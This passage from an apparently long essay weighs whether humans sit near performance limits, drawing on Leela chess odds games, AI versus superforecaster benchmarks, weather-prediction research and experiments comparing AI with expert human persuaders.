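| March 2024 | David Navara | a knight | fast games | 7–3 |
| December 2024 | Awonder Liang | a knight | fast games | 4½–9½ |
| January 2025 | Joel Benjamin | a knight | 60 minutes, plus 30 seconds a move | 4½–3½ |
| January 2025 | Fabiano Caruana, world number two | a knight | 3 minutes, plus 2 seconds a move | ½–8½ |
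| By July 2025 | Hikaru Nakamura | a knight | fast games | 2–14 |
| By July 2025 | Hikaru Nakamura | a rook | 3 minutes, plus 2 seconds a move | 4½–9½ |
| February to December 2025 | Grandmasters in the world's top 50 | a rook | mostly 3 minutes, plus 2 seconds a move | 14½–44½ |
| November 2025 | 17 players with an average rating of 2166 | a rook | 90 minutes, plus 30 seconds a move | 9–22 |
| March 2026 | Jeffery Xiong | a queen, in return for one of his knights | 3 minutes, plus 1 second a move | 20–14 |

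In these games we know the task limit, which is rare elsewhere. A perfect player with an extra rook would almost certainly win every time, but the top-50 grandmasters scored 25%. Leela began each game in a lost position, so it could score only when its opponents made mistakes.

Games between people and programs also avoid the problem of comparing ratings from separate pools. Leela beat Caruana 8.5–0.5, which by the Elo formula is a lead of about 490 points, even though he had an extra knight. Nine casual online games can't establish the lead precisely, but Nakamura's 2–14 loss also suggests that it is large.

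People did much better with more time. From the two sets of rook-odds games, Leela Chess Zero estimates that strong players perform about 600 Elo points better in slow games than in fast ones. It also estimates that a grandmaster rated about 2600 would be evenly matched with Leela in a slow match if Leela started each game without a knight. The best players are rated well above 2600, so Leela's lead over them in slow games is probably worth less than a knight.

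Even with 90 minutes, though, players found it hard to win with an extra rook. In Jerusalem, no player who scored below 97% on an automatic measure of accuracy beat Leela at rook odds, and some who scored 90% to 92% lost.

### The case that people are near the limit elsewhere

Narayanan and Kapoor's case that few real-world tasks leave as much room as chess comes from their April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. It has four steps:

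1. *Power matters more than intelligence.* To judge what AI will do to the world, we should ask how much it helps somebody change their environment.
2. *People get their power from technology more than from biology.* Modern people differ little in body or brain from their distant ancestors, yet they can alter the planet's climate. Compared with people who had no technology, they are in a sense already "superintelligent", and AI is one more technology that adds to their abilities.
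3. *Speed explains the machines' lead in games.* Human abilities do have important limits, notably speed, but most work doesn't require fast reactions or long chains of rapid calculation. Where it does, as in controlling a nuclear reactor, people build narrow automated tools for the fast parts and keep control of the whole.
4. *In many other areas, people are close to the task limit.* These areas have a high *irreducible error*, the error that remains even for a perfect predictor because the outcome is partly random. Narayanan and Kapoor think human performance is "essentially near that limit".

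They then predict that AI "will not be able to meaningfully outperform trained humans" ("particularly teams of ...") at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections. They make the same prediction for "persuading people to act against their own self-interest".

A system that beats the general public would not refute these predictions, because the comparison is with *trained* people. A system that clearly beats trained individuals would count against the forecasting prediction, since "particularly" suggests that Narayanan and Kapoor are more confident about teams but don't exclude individuals. The strongest evidence against it would be a system that beats a team equipped with simple tools.

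They also don't say how large a "meaningful" lead is, or how much allowance to make for what they call minor human limitations. Their examples of these limitations are poor calibration in forecasting and limited patience in persuasion. Forecasts are well calibrated if, for example, events given a 70% chance happen 70% of the time. If a machine won only because it was better calibrated or never got tired, they could say that the prediction had survived. That would be a generous reading, because a machine that never tires could persuade people whom a human would give up on.

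The condition about self-interest excludes many experiments. Narayanan and Kapoor discuss one set of tests that measured only whether people believed a claim or would give a £20 bonus to charity. People may lose nothing by changing an opinion, and they often give to charity willingly, so neither result is much evidence of whether AI could talk somebody into a dangerous act. The persuasion prediction is therefore hard to test, but the systems in Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* already challenge the forecasting prediction.

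### Weak points in the argument

The odds games partly support the speed explanation, because extra time helped people so much. In the match with Benjamin, Leela took only a second or so per move but searched 20,000 to 30,000 positions in that time, so its short thinking time doesn't refute the explanation. Speed can also help where there is no deadline, because it allows more search. But it doesn't obviously explain why AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, surpassed specialists who had years to work on the problem.

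The point about technology also counts against the claim that people are near the limit. If new tools have repeatedly improved human performance, experts at each earlier stage were further from the limit than they may have seemed.

Scott Alexander and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project make this reply using the history of forecasting. They suggest that in 1980, Narayanan and Kapoor would have thought that no one could forecast better than professional pundits. The psychologist Philip Tetlock then identified "superforecasters", people with a record of being among the most accurate in forecasting tournaments. Later improvements came from teams, better ways to weight a crowd's forecasts, and software for modelling probabilities. Alexander and his colleagues see no reason why the latest of these improvements should be the last. They compare belief in a limit near the best human performance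 to learning that the fastest person runs at 25 miles per hour and concluding that nothing in the universe can go faster.

However, past improvement doesn't rule out a nearby limit, because gains can shrink as a limit approaches. Alexander and his colleagues grant that there may not be much room for improvement in forecasting, and that Narayanan and Kapoor chose their example well. Both sides accept that some error is irreducible, but they disagree about whether there is any reason to expect people to be near that level. The AI Futures Project argues that evolution gives no such reason, because life on the African savanna did not select people for their ability to forecast elections accurately.

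### Does "smarter than people" mean anything?

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of Wired, raised a more basic objection in his 2017 essay *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, which is that intelligence has many dimensions, so no single scale can rank every mind. A squirrel can remember where it hid thousands of acorns, and a calculator is better at arithmetic than any mathematician, but neither is simply smarter than a person. Narayanan and Kapoor also deny that different species can be ranked on a single scale of intelligence. Kelly also asked what evidence we have that the limit of intelligence is far above the human level.

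The AI Futures Project replies by citing a half-joking paper by Ben Garfinkel and colleagues, *On the Impossibility of Supersized Machines* (2017), which uses the same reasoning to argue that no machine could be larger than a person. Size also has many dimensions, so it is unclear whether a snake 40 feet long and six inches wide is larger than a human. But a jumbo jet is larger than a human on any sensible measure. Similarly, there may be no answer to whether Mozart was smarter than Einstein, but Mozart was certainly smarter than a tree shrew.

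This reply works when one side is ahead on nearly everything. An AI system that is far better than people at some tasks and worse at others is more like the snake, so Kelly is right that calling it "smarter" explains little. But the inference from chess to science doesn't need a general scale of intelligence, because it concerns one task at a time. Kelly's question about evidence then needs a separate answer for each task.

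### What scores can reveal about the limit

The Brier score is a convenient measure of forecasting accuracy. It is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Forecasters average the score over many questions, and a lower score is better.

Suppose an event has a true probability of 0.8, given everything anyone could know beforehand. A perfect forecaster says 0.8. The squared error is then 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't, so the expected score is

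0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16

Somebody who says 0.7 expects

0.8 × 0.09 + 0.2 × 0.49 = 0.17

In general, if the true probability is *q* and the forecast is *p*, then

expected score = q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

The first term is the irreducible error. The second comes from the forecaster's own mistake and is only 0.01 in the example. So two forecasters can have similar scores even when one gives the true probability and the other is off by ten percentage points. On questions like this, only a small improvement in the score may be possible.

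Nobody observes *q*. Suppose a forecaster answers 1,000 questions, says 0.7 every time, and 800 of the events happen. The average score is 0.17. If every event had a probability of 0.8, the best possible average was 0.16. But if public records that nobody had thought to examine showed exactly which 800 events would happen, the best possible average was 0. The forecaster's answers, the outcomes and the score are the same in both cases, so we can't tell from the score which case we are in.

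Good calibration doesn't show that a forecaster has reached the limit either. Suppose half the events had a probability of 0.95 and the other half 0.65, and a forecaster who couldn't tell them apart said 0.8 for all of them. Since 80% of the events would happen, the forecaster would be perfectly calibrated, with an expected score of 0.16. Someone who could tell the two groups apart would expect a better score, about 0.14.

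If a system predicts better than the best people, they had not reached the limit. For example, if it reliably scores 0.14 on questions where the best people score 0.16 (lower is better), with the same information and at the same time, then 0.16 was not the limit. There must be enough questions to rule out luck, and the system must not have seen the answers. Failing to beat people is a much weaker sign that they have reached the limit, because the system may have missed the same evidence they did.

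### Do the best people cluster near a limit?

The pattern among the best people may be indirect evidence of where the limit lies. In the comments on the AI Futures Project's reply, a defender of the reply argues that people near a universal limit should bunch together just below it. Instead, the larger the group, the better its best mathematician, all the way up to Einstein. This suggests that the best human performance is limited by how rarely exceptional people are born, rather than by a universal limit.

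A critic answers that the greatest minds do seem to be close in ability. Aristotle lived when the world had perhaps 50 million people and Einstein when it had billions, yet they seem roughly comparable. Another commenter points out that the size of the human pelvis limits the size of a baby's head. The similarity could therefore reflect a limit on human brains that a machine wouldn't share, and the critic accepts this as a likely cause.

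But Aristotle and Einstein may seem similar in ability even if there is no limit. If ability follows a bell curve, one person in 50 million is about 5.5 standard deviations above average, and one in 8 billion is about 6.3. A population 160 times as large therefore raises the expected peak by less than one standard deviation. The AI Futures Project thinks talent has a longer tail than this, in which case the peak should rise faster. Nobody has a scale for comparing Aristotle with Einstein, however, so their apparent similarity is poor evidence for or against a limit.

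### Chaos and the weather

Weather forecasting is one of the few fields where scientists have tried to calculate the task limit. The atmosphere is *chaotic*, meaning tiny differences in its starting state grow until they change the outcome completely. Nobody can measure every gust of wind, so every forecast starts with errors that eventually make it useless.

The usual estimate of how far ahead weather can be forecast is two weeks. *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2025) traces this estimate to a 1966 report by Jule Charney and colleagues, who found that errors in an early computer model doubled every five days. If errors of every size doubled at that rate, there would be no fixed limit, because each halving of the starting error would extend the forecast by five days.

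The meteorologist Edward Lorenz proposed in 1969 that smaller errors grow faster, an idea now famous as the butterfly effect. If so, each improvement in measurement extends the forecast by less than the one before. For example, if the first halving of the error adds four days, the next adds two, the next adds one, and so on, all the improvements together can never add more than eight days.

Later estimates are a little longer than two weeks. According to Vonich and Hakim, one study found that cutting today's starting errors to a tenth would extend useful forecasts outside the tropics to about 15 days. Other researchers ran the same detailed model twice from almost identical starting points. The two runs lost all resemblance after about 17 days outside the tropics and more than 20 days in the tropics.

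Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, report that AI weather models now outperform the best physics-based ones on many common measures. The AI models were trained on about 40 years of weather records. Sceptics had overestimated how much data a useful forecast needs, with one earlier estimate at about 10³⁰ years.

Yet the AI models don't reproduce the butterfly effect. After a tiny change to the starting state, errors grow explosively in a physics-based model but slowly in an AI model. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (2026) found the same weakness in four newer AI models. Hassanzadeh and colleagues think the weakness also explains why the forecasts are so good. The training data leave out small, fast movements of air, so a model can learn their usual effect on large weather patterns without tracking them and their rapidly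 growing errors.

They tested this idea on a simplified system with 8 slow variables and 256 fast ones. AI models given only widely spaced values of the slow variables forecast those variables about seven times better than models given everything. A similar pattern appeared in Pangu-Weather, an existing AI weather model. The version with 24-hour steps made useful forecasts for 9.3 days. The version with one-hour steps did so for only 2.0 days, and its errors grew more like those in a physics-based model.

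Vonich and Hakim challenge the two-week limit more directly. They repeatedly adjusted the starting state of GraphCast, another AI weather model, to bring its forecast closer to the weather that actually followed. Across 732 starting times in 2020, this cut the ten-day forecast error by an average of 86%. In a smaller set of longer runs, some skill lasted for 33 days.

But Vonich and Hakim could make these adjustments only because they already knew how the weather had turned out, which a forecaster can't know. When they gave the adjusted starting states to Pangu-Weather, its error fell by 21% at best, so much of the improvement in GraphCast's forecasts probably came from compensating for GraphCast's own flaws. The experiment shows that there are starting states from which GraphCast can forecast accurately much further ahead, but Vonich and Hakim leave open whether anyone could find them in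 time to use them.

The weather therefore supports half of Narayanan and Kapoor's claim. Chaos can limit prediction, and a more intelligent forecaster can't simply reason past that limit. But the limit is above what an unaided person can predict by looking at the sky, and AI improved even on physics-based models that experts had refined for decades. Elections and wars may be just as hard to predict, but nobody has equations for them or can run the same country twice from almost identical starting points, so the practical way to look for room for improvement is to see whether anything can reliably beat the best human forecasters.

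## Forecasting as a test of the limit

Forecasting is a good place to look for a human ceiling, partly because two critics of the inference, Narayanan and Kapoor, chose it themselves. They named it in April 2025, when the best people were still clearly ahead of AI, so it wasn't selected to favour AI. Forecasts can also be scored against objective outcomes, such as who won an election, whereas good judges can disagree about the quality of a translation. And a system can't have memorised the answer to a question about next month.

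That last advantage disappears if researchers test a model on past events, because the model may have learned the outcome in training or may find it in a later news article. The comparisons below therefore use questions that people and models answered before anyone knew the outcome, except where noted.

### How ForecastBench works

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, in which AI systems give probabilities for 500 yes-or-no questions every two weeks. Half are *dataset questions*, which software generates from regularly updated records. One was whether the Philippines would have more riots in a given 30 days than its recent average. The other half are *market questions*, which come from prediction markets and forecasting sites. On a market where a bet pays $1 if the event happens, a price of 36 cents amounts to a forecast of 36%. The two halves count equally toward the overall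 score.

The human side consists of 39 superforecasters who answered one set of questions in July 2024. The newest systems have never answered the same questions as these people, so raw Brier scores would favour whoever got the easier set. The institute corrects for this in two ways:

- *Market questions.* It subtracts the market's own Brier score. Someone who scores 0.12 where the market scored 0.15 gets −0.03, and so ranks above someone who scores 0.06 where the market scored 0.05.
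- *Dataset questions.* It estimates how hard each question was from the scores of everyone who answered it, which links forecasters who never met. If A beats B by 0.02 on the questions they share, and B beats C by 0.01 on others, then A should be about 0.03 better than C.

Each further link in such a chain adds error, and the chain from July 2024 to the present gets longer every month.

*How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, October 2025) reported an adjusted score of 0.081 for superforecasters and 0.101 for the best model, OpenAI's GPT-4.5. A perfect score is 0 and always answering 50% would score 0.25, so superforecasters had closed 68% of the gap between the two, and GPT-4.5 had closed 60%. Models had already passed the general public, whose median forecast had fallen in a year from second place, behind only the superforecasters, to 22nd.

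*LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, by Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds, reports that the gap was 0.017 by January 2026. An early version of xAI's Grok 4.20 and a system from the British startup Cassi tied for second place. But Grok's score was 0.102, no better than GPT-4.5's earlier score. The gap had narrowed because the superforecasters' adjusted score had worsened slightly, even though their forecasts were 18 months old. The institute recalculates these scores as more questions resolve, so a change of 0.003 is weak evidence about whether AI has improved.

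The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported a larger change in July 2026. Cassi's system now led the AI entries, and the difference between its accuracy and the superforecasters' was not statistically significant. If the two were equally accurate, a difference at least as large as the one measured would arise by chance 41% of the time. For the entries from xAI and Google DeepMind, the figure was between 14% and 16%.

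Failing to find a difference doesn't show that there is none, a caveat that also applies to Microsoft's 2018 claim about translation. The Forecasting Research Institute acknowledges that its method for bridging the years since 2024 grows less reliable, and that rankings may change as more questions resolve. It describes the results as more consistent with parity than with AI being better.

AI did best on dataset questions, where it had caught up with the superforecasters by May. In July, 17 entries ranked above them on a preliminary list. These questions mostly involve looking up figures and working out how often something has happened before, which suits a machine. But Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction allows people to use simple automated tools, and a superforecaster with a small statistics program might also do much better on questions about riots or interest rates. The institute finds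 it more significant that Cassi's system also ranked above the superforecasters' median on market questions, since these often require judgment about one-off events.

### Is the human baseline fair?

Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, replied a week later in *Not So Fast*. It objects that the institute compared AI systems that keep improving with human performance from 2024. The superforecasters also worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, although they normally rely heavily on discussion and updating. The company cites randomised trials in which teams consistently did better than individuals. It also objects that the questions can too easily be settled from databases. One "market" question was whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record, whereas Good Judgment's clients ask about unprecedented political situations.

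Good Judgment has a commercial interest in the answer, but its point about teams is good, because Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction applies particularly to teams. Taking the median of 39 forecasts partly cancels out individual errors, as a team would, but it leaves out the other benefit of a team, which is that somebody may notice a fact that changes everyone's mind.

The institute planned a new round of superforecaster predictions for autumn 2026, which would address the complaint that the existing ones are old. No results appear to have been published yet. Good Judgment fears that predictions from another round like the last would also become outdated. It would prefer an open contest with continual updating and questions nominated by decision-makers.

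### Copying the market

Forecasters can get a respectable score on the market questions in ForecastBench's main leaderboard by submitting the prices they are shown. GPT-4.5 nearly did this. Bastani and colleagues found that its forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices, and that 26 of 122 matched exactly. A system that relies on the market price this way can't be much more accurate than people, because its accuracy comes from the crowd that set the price.

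*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) tested whether 527 entries had beaten the market. Of these, 442 did significantly worse than the market price, and none did significantly better after a correction for running so many tests. Before the correction, two entries, Cassi's system and the superforecasters, appeared to beat the market. Luck alone would produce about two such results if the 90 or so entries that weren't clearly worse had no real advantage over the market.

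Dominus thinks it fair to judge these two without the correction, since other people had singled them out before the analysis. On that basis, both probably beat the market (p = 0.004 for Cassi and 0.017 for the superforecasters). The reasoning works for the superforecasters, who earned their title in earlier tournaments, but less well for Cassi. The institute singled Cassi out because it came top on what must have been many of the same questions, so luck may have helped it get noticed.

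The market also had an advantage in this test. It was scored on its price on the day forecasts were due, which was more accurate (a Brier score of 0.077) than the price entrants saw, which was ten days old by then (0.084). On the public leaderboard, 69 of 273 entries beat the older price, though some of those leads will also be luck.

The institute also ran its own basic models with and without the market price. Dominus reports the results on an index where higher is better and always answering 50% scores 50. A typical model scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it. Submitting the price unchanged would have scored 70.9, so the models' adjustments made their forecasts less accurate. On the same index, Cassi's system scored 76.6 and the superforecasters, who had also seen the prices, scored 75.6. That one-point lead is weak evidence, because half of the superforecasters' overall score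 comes from only 57 resolved market questions, and the other half from 521 dataset questions.

Good Judgment points to a Financial Times test that compared an AI system with the market and superforecasters on the US Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions. The AI was only as accurate as the market and, according to its own explanations, relied heavily on market-based trackers. Good Judgment says superforecasters have consistently beaten the market on these decisions. However, the test used past decisions, with precautions against leaked answers, and the Fed makes only eight scheduled decisions a year.

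### Professionals against bots on the same questions

The forecasting website Metaculus avoids the problem of an old baseline by having people and bots answer the same new questions. Each bot consists of one or more language models and software that searches for news, prompts the models for several forecasts and combines them. The people are ten "Pros", whom Metaculus chooses for their forecasting records on the site.

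In the spring 2026 tournament, the Pros had three days for each question and could see one another's forecasts and discuss them. The bots answered in the last 90 minutes without seeing what the Pros had said. Metaculus picked the ten best bots by their results on a separate set of questions, so that luck on the shared questions couldn't affect which bots made the team. It then combined each side's forecasts, using the median for yes-or-no questions.

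For a yes-or-no question, the head-to-head score is

100 × ln(bots' probability ÷ Pros' probability)

where both probabilities are for what actually happened. If the Pros gave it 81% and the bots 80%, the bots score about −1.2. If the bots gave it only 66%, they score about −20. Zero means the two sides did equally well.

| Season | Bots' average score | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
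| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.9 to 2.4 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −7 to 6, worked out from the p-value |

The bots showed no clear improvement during the first four seasons, then almost caught up with the Pros within a year. Metaculus notes that in spring the Pros still did better on 64% of the questions, but the bots tended to win by more when they won. The bots did better than the Pros on questions with numeric answers and worse on the other types, though there were few questions of each type.

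*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the Pros' small lead in summer could easily be luck. Individually, though, four Pros still beat every bot, and Pros took six of the top ten places, down from nine in spring.

These tournaments come closest to the conditions that Narayanan and Kapoor set, because the people are trained, work as a team and can use tools. However, the tools may not all be simple ones. According to Telling the Future, a newsletter whose author works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, top human forecasters already use AI to find information and supplement their analysis. When AI only draws with the human team, some of the team's performance may therefore be due to AI.

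### The Metaculus Cup, and how much fifty questions can show

People and bots compete individually in the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal forecasting contest. In spring 2026, a bot from Preseen finished third, behind two people. In July, Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten reported that Metaculus forecasters gave a bot a 15% chance of winning the summer Cup. A bot won it on 5 September, and other bots came second and fifth in a field of hundreds (the Hindustan Times). Jeffrey Liang built the winner in less than 150 hours for about $2,000, and it finished ahead of entries from well-funded startups.

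The Cup has only about fifty questions, so luck has a large effect on the results. In the earlier example, events have a true probability of 80%, and one forecaster always says 80% while another always says 70%. On average, 40 of 50 such events will happen. There is about a 19% chance that 37 or fewer will happen, in which case the forecaster who says 70% gets the better Brier score. With 500 questions, that forecaster would get the better score well under 1% of the time.

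Real scores are just as noisy. In Metaculus's spring comparison, the leading individuals' average scores had margins of error of six to eight points over about 99 questions. With half as many questions, the margins would be roughly nine to eleven points, yet first and tenth place were only five points apart. Some of this noise affects everyone who answers the same questions, so the ranking is slightly less random than the margins suggest. Even so, partway through the summer Cup, only two people and two bots from the spring's top ten were in the top ten again, and one of Preseen's bots had fallen to 40th.

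Three different bots in the top five are better evidence than a single winner would be, because all three are less likely to have been lucky. But they don't show that bots are better than the best people. The Hindustan Times points out that the Cup's human entrants aren't necessarily the world's best forecasters, and Telling the Future compares such contests to exhibition matches. The Cup also rewards entrants who get close to the right answer early and stay there, which probably helps bots, since they can recheck every question at any hour.

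Profits are even harder to interpret, because they depend on the number of bets as well as the accuracy of the forecasts. One of Preseen's developers turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on Kalshi, a prediction market. Alexander thinks that people with the same skill could also beat such markets, but would need hours to find and analyse each mispriced bet, while a bot can bet on hundreds of markets a week.

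### Long-range, conditional and causal questions

Almost all of this evidence concerns events a few weeks or months away. The Cup covers four months, but governments and companies often need forecasts several years ahead. Yann Riviere, a forecaster at the AI company Mantic, thinks people still have an advantage at these longer forecasts, though good AI forecasters haven't existed long enough to test this properly. Alexander's contest with Metaculus will extend the evidence a little. Astral Codex Ten's *Suggest Questions For The 2027 ACX/Metaculus Prediction Contest* invites AI agents to compete on about 35 questions resolving by the end of 2027.

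Another measure of skill is how far ahead a forecaster can predict with a given reliability. A 2015 study by the psychologist Barbara Mellers and colleagues found that superforecasters could tell what would happen from what wouldn't as reliably at 300 days as ordinary forecasters could at 60. A bot that was as reliable at 600 days as superforecasters are at 300 would be well ahead of them, and that lead would be easier to grasp than a small difference in Brier scores.

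*Conditional* questions ask how likely one event is if another happens, such as a stock-market crash if the Democrats win the next election. In November 2026, Astral Codex Ten reported that the Forecasting Research Institute had tested AI on these about a year earlier and found it significantly worse at them than at ordinary questions. The institute's experts thought AI was still behind top superforecasters, and were working on a better measure. Cassi disagrees, and according to Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 461*, it already sells conditional forecasts to institutions, though its confidence in them rests on its own assessment. Testing is slow because researchers can score a conditional forecast only if the condition comes true. If each condition has a 20% chance, they need 500 questions to get about 100 results.

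Somebody choosing a policy needs to answer a *causal* question. Suppose a weak economy makes voters turn to the Democrats and then continues after the election. A Democratic win would predict a weak economy without having caused it. A forecaster can try to separate causation from correlation by considering combinations of other facts, such as whether the economy was already weak or the country was at war. Ten such facts, each true or false, give 1,024 combinations, which is far too many for a person to consider but manageable for a machine.

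Answers to causal questions are harder to check, because nobody can rerun an election with a different winner. The institute therefore uses Freeciv, a strategy game about building a civilisation. Researchers can load a saved game, change one thing and play on many times to observe the range of outcomes and the effect of the change. They still have to assume that the difference in difficulty between ordinary and causal questions is similar in the real world.

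Forecasters may also do poorly at predicting AI progress. Alexander says that the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated it every year. In summer 2026, they gave AI a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Problems, which are famous unsolved problems in mathematics, by the end of the year. Some experts think these underestimates are all the same mistake, since AI's abilities in different areas tend to improve together. Others suspect that the usual method of starting from historical frequencies works badly for AI.

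### Reaching the best people or passing them

Alexander's test, which he set out in July 2026, is what happens after forecasting bots match the best people. If they level off there, he thinks there may be something special about the human level, and Narayanan and Kapoor may also be right about persuasion and research, at least for the near future. If the bots go far beyond the best people, we should worry that they will do the same at other skills. Alexander expected to have a good idea of the answer within a year and a decisive answer within two.

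A draw doesn't favour either side. People who extrapolated the trend expected AI to catch up at about this time, and Narayanan and Kapoor ruled out only that AI would *meaningfully* outperform trained people. The two most recent Metaculus seasons also don't show whether bots are levelling off. Alexander puts their rate of improvement at 0.9 points a month. If that applied to the head-to-head score, the bots would have gained 3.6 points in the roughly four months between seasons. They gained 1.0, give or take about seven points, which is compatible with continued progress, no progress or some decline.

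The earlier Metaculus results suggest a standard for a meaningful lead. In the second quarter of 2025, the Pros beat the bots by 20 points, and hardly anyone doubted that the Pros were better. If a bot team beat the Pros by 20 points, with the Pros free to confer and use simple tools, it would be hard to call the difference minor. A repeated lead of five or ten points would be more debatable. The questions would also have to include plenty of geopolitics, because Alexander's impression in July was that bots were slightly ahead in finance and people slightly ahead in everything else.

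There are practical reasons to expect AI forecasts to improve further. Telling the Future reports that AI agents still can't read some web pages that people can, which should be fairly easy to fix. Developers can also test a bot repeatedly on past questions, giving it only the information available at the time, to see which changes would have improved its forecasts. People can't practise this way because they can't forget what happened. If developers can keep out leaked answers, this gives bots some of the repeated practice that self-play provided in chess.

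If bots' accuracy does level off, extra data could help show whether they have reached the task limit. Mantic, for example, gives its AI unusual paywalled datasets. If a bot's accuracy has levelled off but rises when such data is added, the bot had not reached the limit of what anyone could know.

The choice of questions can also make a better forecaster's lead look small. About half of ForecastBench's market questions have prices within five percentage points of 0% or 100%. If an event has a true probability of 97% and a forecaster says 95%, the error adds only 0.0004 to the expected Brier score. On questions like these, even a perfect forecaster would barely beat a good one. To find out whether forecasters could do much better, researchers need more questions on which good forecasters are uncertain or disagree.

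If bots clearly beat human forecasters, that would refute Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about forecasting and show that AI can surpass people in a field without exact rules or unlimited practice. A plateau in the bots' performance could mean only that elections and wars are partly random, which would be no reason to expect a plateau in mathematics.

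## Persuasion: what expert humans were beaten at

Forecasting bots have so far only matched the best people. In persuasion, the other field Narayanan and Kapoor named, AI has clearly beaten champion debaters and professional fundraisers. But these contests were all typed chats between strangers, and AI's lead over the debaters disappeared when researchers limited its messages to human length and speed.

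### What counts as persuading somebody

Researchers can measure three different things:

- *A change of stated attitude.* People rate their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, have a conversation, and rate it again. Researchers compare the result with that of a control group who talked about something else. Changing a rating costs nothing.
- *A costly act.* People put their name on a real petition, or give away money that they could have kept.
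- *An act against one's own interest.* People do something that leaves them worse off by their own standards, such as sending their savings to a swindler. A gift to charity doesn't count if the giver is glad to have made it.

How well an AI changes people's attitudes is a poor guide to how well it gets them to act. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, had AI models talk to British adults about real petitions. In two experiments with 14,779 people, those who talked to a persuasive AI were 12.8 and 19.7 percentage points more likely to sign than a control group. But the models and instructions that changed attitudes most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across 15 conditions in the first experiment and 0.18 across eight strategies in the second,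 and neither differed significantly from zero.

Of the eight strategies, giving people information about the issue changed attitudes the most and increased signatures the least, though it still raised signing by 16.2 points. One likely reason is that the two effects occurred in different people. Attitudes changed mostly among those who had not supported the petition, while the extra signatures came mostly from those who already supported it and only needed prompting.

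### Early comparisons with ordinary people

Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, compared GPT-4 with people in online debates. When GPT-4 had personal information about its opponent, it was more persuasive than a human debater in 64.4% of the comparisons that had a winner. This is equivalent to the study's 81.2% increase in the odds of agreement (odds of 1.812 to 1). Without personal information, the odds rose by only 21.3%, according to the 2024 preprint, *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models*. That converts to about 55%, a lead that could easily be due to chance.

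Other experiments cast doubt on whether personal information explains much. Argyle et al. (2025) found no evidence that tailoring a message to the reader, or letting the reader interact with the AI, worked much better than a single generic message. But *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) found that conversations with GPT-4o were 41% more persuasive than a written message from the same model, and conversations with GPT-4.5 were 52% more persuasive.

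One early result seemed to show a limit near the human level. *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion* (Hackenburg, Tappin et al., 2025) used 24 models of very different sizes to write 720 messages about US politics. Its preprint, *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion* (2024), reports that, with 25,982 participants, the leading models were barely more persuasive than models a tenth of their size or smaller. Larger models seemed to do better only because they more reliably stayed on topic and wrote coherently, so making a model larger adds little once it can do both. The experiment tested only single messages, however, which gave the models no chance to answer objections or bring up more facts.

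### AI against expert persuaders

The strongest evidence comes from four experiments that researchers at Oxford, other universities and the UK government's AI Security Institute ran between October 2025 and May 2026. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports on 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. The researchers registered all four experiments before collecting data.

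The first three experiments measured attitudes. Each participant rated a position on one of ten British policy issues, and software then randomly matched them with a human or AI persuader without telling them which. The two exchanged typed messages for up to ten turns, usually over about 14 minutes, and the participant then rated the position again. The control group chatted with ChatGPT-4o about a non-political topic. The AI persuaders were leading models such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, instructed to persuade by providing information.

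Earlier studies had mostly used unmotivated people as persuaders, so Hackenburg and colleagues looked for skilled persuaders and paid them to win. The effects below are in percentage points, and the effect on attitudes is relative to the control group.

| Human persuaders | Pay and preparation | Effect on attitudes | AI's lead (95% confidence interval) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 132 random laypeople | £12 an hour, £10 bonus for the top tenth | 4.7 | 8.2 (6.7 to 9.7) |
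| 87 selected laypeople | £24 an hour, about £8 bonus per conversation, prizes up to £1,000, 3 hours of practice | 7.2 | 5.6 (4.1 to 7.1) |
| 19 professional canvassers | £140 an hour, prizes up to £1,000, a week's notice of the issues | 6.9 | 5.9 (4.3 to 7.5) |
| 56 elite debaters | £30 an hour, about £8.50 bonus per conversation, prizes up to £1,000, 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 | 4.6 (3.1 to 6.1) |
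| 43 of the debaters, after coaching | As before, with about £10 bonus per conversation and 8 hours of coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 (2.5 to 5.7) |

The selected laypeople were roughly the top tenth of 1,154 entrants in a four-round persuasion tournament. Superforecasters were found in much the same way. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. The debaters also voted on which policy positions everyone would argue for. The canvassers came from a British fundraising firm, and half had held more than about 10,000 canvassing conversations in their careers.

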